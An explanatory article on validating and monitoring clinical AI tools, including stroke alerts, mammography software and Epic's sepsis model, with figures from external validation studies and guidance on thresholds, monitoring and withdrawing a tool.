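A tool can perform well on average but badly for some groups of patients. Fazilati and colleagues warn that a model can look reliable in its developer's data and then fail on other devices or at other sites. A stroke team should therefore report sensitivity for each clot location and scanner, and a screening programme should report it by age, breast density and mammography machine.

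Most of these groups will be small. If a tool flags 15 of 20 LVOs on one scanner, its sensitivity there is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from 53% to 89%. Someone should review the five missed scans without waiting for more cases. If all five have thicker slices than scans from the other scanners, the hospital may be able to fix the problem quickly.

### Testing the staff as well as the software

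Suppose the software flags 92% of LVOs, the specialist opens 90% of those alerts in time, and she recognises the clot on 95% of the scans she opens. The alert then works for 0.92 × 0.90 × 0.95, or 79%, of patients with an LVO. Improving the software can't help the patients whose alerts she doesn't open in time or whose clots she doesn't recognise.

After the silent test, the hospital should switch the alerts on for a trial period and measure how staff respond. It should also check the scans the tool does not flag. If radiologists miss more clots on those scans than they did before, they may be taking the lack of an alert to mean there is no clot.

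### The Epic sepsis alert

Epic Systems sells health-record software to hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that repeatedly estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from the record, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. Their figures give this table for the alert threshold the hospital used:

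| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases (sensitivity 33%, specificity 83%, PPV 12%). Most of the sepsis patients it found were already getting antibiotics on time. Only 183 were not, so staff would have had to respond to alerts for about 38 patients to reach one whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

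The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains why Epic's own figures were higher. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In effect, it trained the model to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then asked how well the model did before clinicians had begun to act. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They took the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that helps to reveal sepsis) as a sign that a clinician suspected it. In 85% of the sepsis cases, one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. The model's performance depended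 heavily on which predictions they counted:

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any of the orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is no better than guessing. The PPV was about the same as the prevalence, so a patient with an early alert was no more likely to develop sepsis than any other patient. The model appeared accurate mainly because it could use evidence of the clinicians' suspicions, such as an order for antibiotics.

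This is a demanding test, because a lactate order may be routine and the record contains less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues checked the effect of limited data with a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Lack of data therefore explains some of the decline, but the AUC of Epic's model fell further. In response, a spokesperson for Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that hospitals using the model in other ways had published evidence of benefits to patients.

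### What version 2 improved

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits at four health systems. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. When they counted only predictions made before clinicians seemed to suspect sepsis, the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. For the patients the model caught, its warning came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinicians' first order, depending on the site.

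This is an improvement, but the alerts are still a burden. At thresholds that found 60% of cases, between 74% and 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. Those thresholds ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital can't safely copy another hospital's threshold.

The 60% sensitivity also excludes some patients. Version 2 can't score people reliably in their first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong, Currey and colleagues excluded those who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, sensitivity there falls from 60% to 42%.

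Because the alerts were already in use, they may also have improved the model's apparent accuracy. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if a clinician orders a culture and gives antibiotics. An alert that prompts these steps can therefore help turn a false positive into a true one. The recorded rate of sepsis didn't change after the switch to version 2, which suggests this effect was small.

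Dutta and colleagues' silent test avoids the problem. They found no decline under Sepsis-3 when they counted only predictions made before the first blood culture or antibiotic order. But the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used the first lactate order as the cutoff, which was often the earliest sign of suspicion in Kamran and colleagues' data. In the same analysis, the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38, probably because sepsis was more common among the remaining patients. A supplier could therefore present the same result as a decline or an improvement by choosing which measure to report.

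A warning may be too late even if it comes before the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. At two of the four health systems that tested version 2, the median warning came less than 5 hours before that point.

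Trials of other sepsis alerts show mixed effects on treatment. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* reports a trial in which early treatment was equally common with and without the alert, at about 39%. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised study of 598 emergency patients in which alerting clinicians and messaging a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. In a Thai trial, a model with an AUC of 0.93 cut it by only 4 minutes, from 50 to 46. The Thai staff were already quick, so even an excellent model could save little time. The same may be true of the stroke centre at Northwell.

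A hospital that tests an alert should record when staff first acted on their own suspicion, and count separately the cases in which the alert came first. For a stroke alert, the hospital should note when someone first phoned the specialist. For software that marks mammograms, the radiologist can record an opinion before seeing the marks, because a correct mark on a cancer she has already spotted doesn't help the patient.

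### What a hospital can watch each week

Once the tool is in use, some measures are available almost immediately, while others take years:

| Measure | When it is available | What a change may signal |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scans flagged, and share with no valid output | Weekly | A new scanner or setting, a software update, different patients |
| Minutes from scan to specialist's view | Weekly | Staff ignoring alerts, too few staff, slow processing |
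| Callback rate | Weekly | More first-time attenders, new readers, too much trust in the software's marks |
| LVOs the tool missed | Monthly, from radiologists' reports | Different clots, poorer images, a faulty update |
| PPV and cancer detection rate | Months, after assessment and enough cancers | More false alarms, or more missed cancers |
| Arrival to start of clot removal | Months | Delays after the alert, or a different mix of patients |
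| Disability after a stroke | At 90 days, but years to collect enough patients | Later treatment, or sicker patients |
| Interval cancers | Two to three years, plus registry delays | Missed cancers, or a change in who attends |

Weekly callback rates vary considerably by chance. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 women a week and normally calls back 3.5%. It should expect about 35 callbacks a week, and almost every week will have between 18 and 52 (three standard deviations either side). If the true rate rises to 4.5%, a typical week will have 45, which is still within that range. But over eight weeks the total will be about 360 instead of 280, well outside the expected range of about 231 to 329. The clinic should check both the latest week, to catch sudden failures, and a running total, to catch slow changes.

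Cancers are too rare for the clinic to check its detection rate weekly. At 8.6 cancers detected per 1,000 women, it would find four or fewer in about one week out of 14 by chance alone. If the detection rate fell by a fifth, the clinic would need about six months to detect the drop by the same standard.

Interpreting a change often takes two measures. If a stroke tool flags more scans and its PPV falls, it is probably raising more false alarms, but if the PPV holds steady or rises, more patients may be having strokes. If the tool flags fewer scans, the hospital should check whether radiologists are finding more LVOs on the unflagged ones.

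Software that leaves mammograms unread offers no such check. Suppose it leaves 7,000 of 10,000 mammograms unread, and radiologists would have found one or two cancers among them. If radiologists read a random 1,000 of the 7,000 as an audit, they would usually find none. The programme would have to audit tens of thousands of mammograms or wait for interval cancers to be diagnosed.

A tool's measured performance can also fall because the tool works. If a sepsis alert leads to treatment that prevents organ damage, the patient may never meet the definition of sepsis, and the alert will count as a false alarm. Stroke alerts don't have this problem, because the clot is visible on the scan whatever treatment follows.

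Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC for each week of their study and found no drift. That is reassuring, but they tested the model only from March to August, so its performance during a winter of flu and other respiratory infections was still untested.

### When to change the threshold or withdraw the tool

Before the tool goes live, while nobody has a reason to defend it, a hospital should agree on what would make it act. The right response depends on what has changed.

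A new threshold is enough if the tool still ranks patients well but its scores have shifted, for instance after a change of scanner. The hospital can check the ranking by calculating the AUC on recent patients. The threshold may also need to change if the clinic gains or loses capacity, or if a new treatment changes how much harm a missed case causes.

If the AUC has fallen, no threshold will restore the old performance, and the hospital should suspend the tool until someone finds the cause. It should also suspend the tool if many scans produce no output or if sensitivity is clearly below the agreed minimum. It should withdraw the tool if it no longer helps, for example because specialists now usually hear about a stroke before the alert arrives, or because callbacks have been higher for long enough to show that the additional ones aren't finding more cancers.

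A stroke alert is easy to suspend because the usual process is still running, but software that has replaced a second reader is much harder to suspend. A screening programme that has let radiologists go can't quickly bring them back, so it needs a plan for working without the software before it starts using it.

An update to the tool also needs a new test. The hospital can keep a set of its own past scans with known outcomes and run each new version on them before switching to it.

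Hospitals can be slow to drop a tool. Wong, Currey and colleagues report that more than 100 health care organisations were still using Epic's original sepsis model in August 2025, four years after the first Michigan study. The model may work well at some of them, since the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that it did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A hospital can only find out whether the model works well there by testing it locally.

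### What reporting guidelines and regulators expect

Four guidelines set out what researchers should report about clinical AI, each for a different kind of study:

| Guideline | Kind of study | Points that researchers should report |
|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI | Diagnostic accuracy | How they selected patients, and whether they set the threshold in advance |
| TRIPOD+AI | Developing or testing a prediction model | How they chose the sample size, and how performance varied between groups |
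| DECIDE-AI | Small early studies in live care | Who used the tool, how it fitted into their work, and any errors or safety problems |
| CONSORT-AI | Randomised trials | The software version, how they handled poor-quality inputs, and how staff used the output |

A hospital can use the guidelines as a checklist when it reads a supplier's evidence, but they don't set a pass mark. A study with 20 cases can follow every item and still be far too small. The guidelines are also for studies, so they don't replace a hospital's own monitoring plan.

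The US FDA doesn't set a standard number of cases for studies of sensitivity and specificity either, according to Innolitics. Unless the rules for a particular device give a figure, the manufacturer has to link its claim to a pass mark and show that a study of the planned size is likely to meet it if the device works. The FDA's 2025 guidance on planned updates to AI devices includes questions about how the manufacturer chose the sample size, traded sensitivity against specificity, and dealt with missing data, and a hospital can ask its supplier for the answers.
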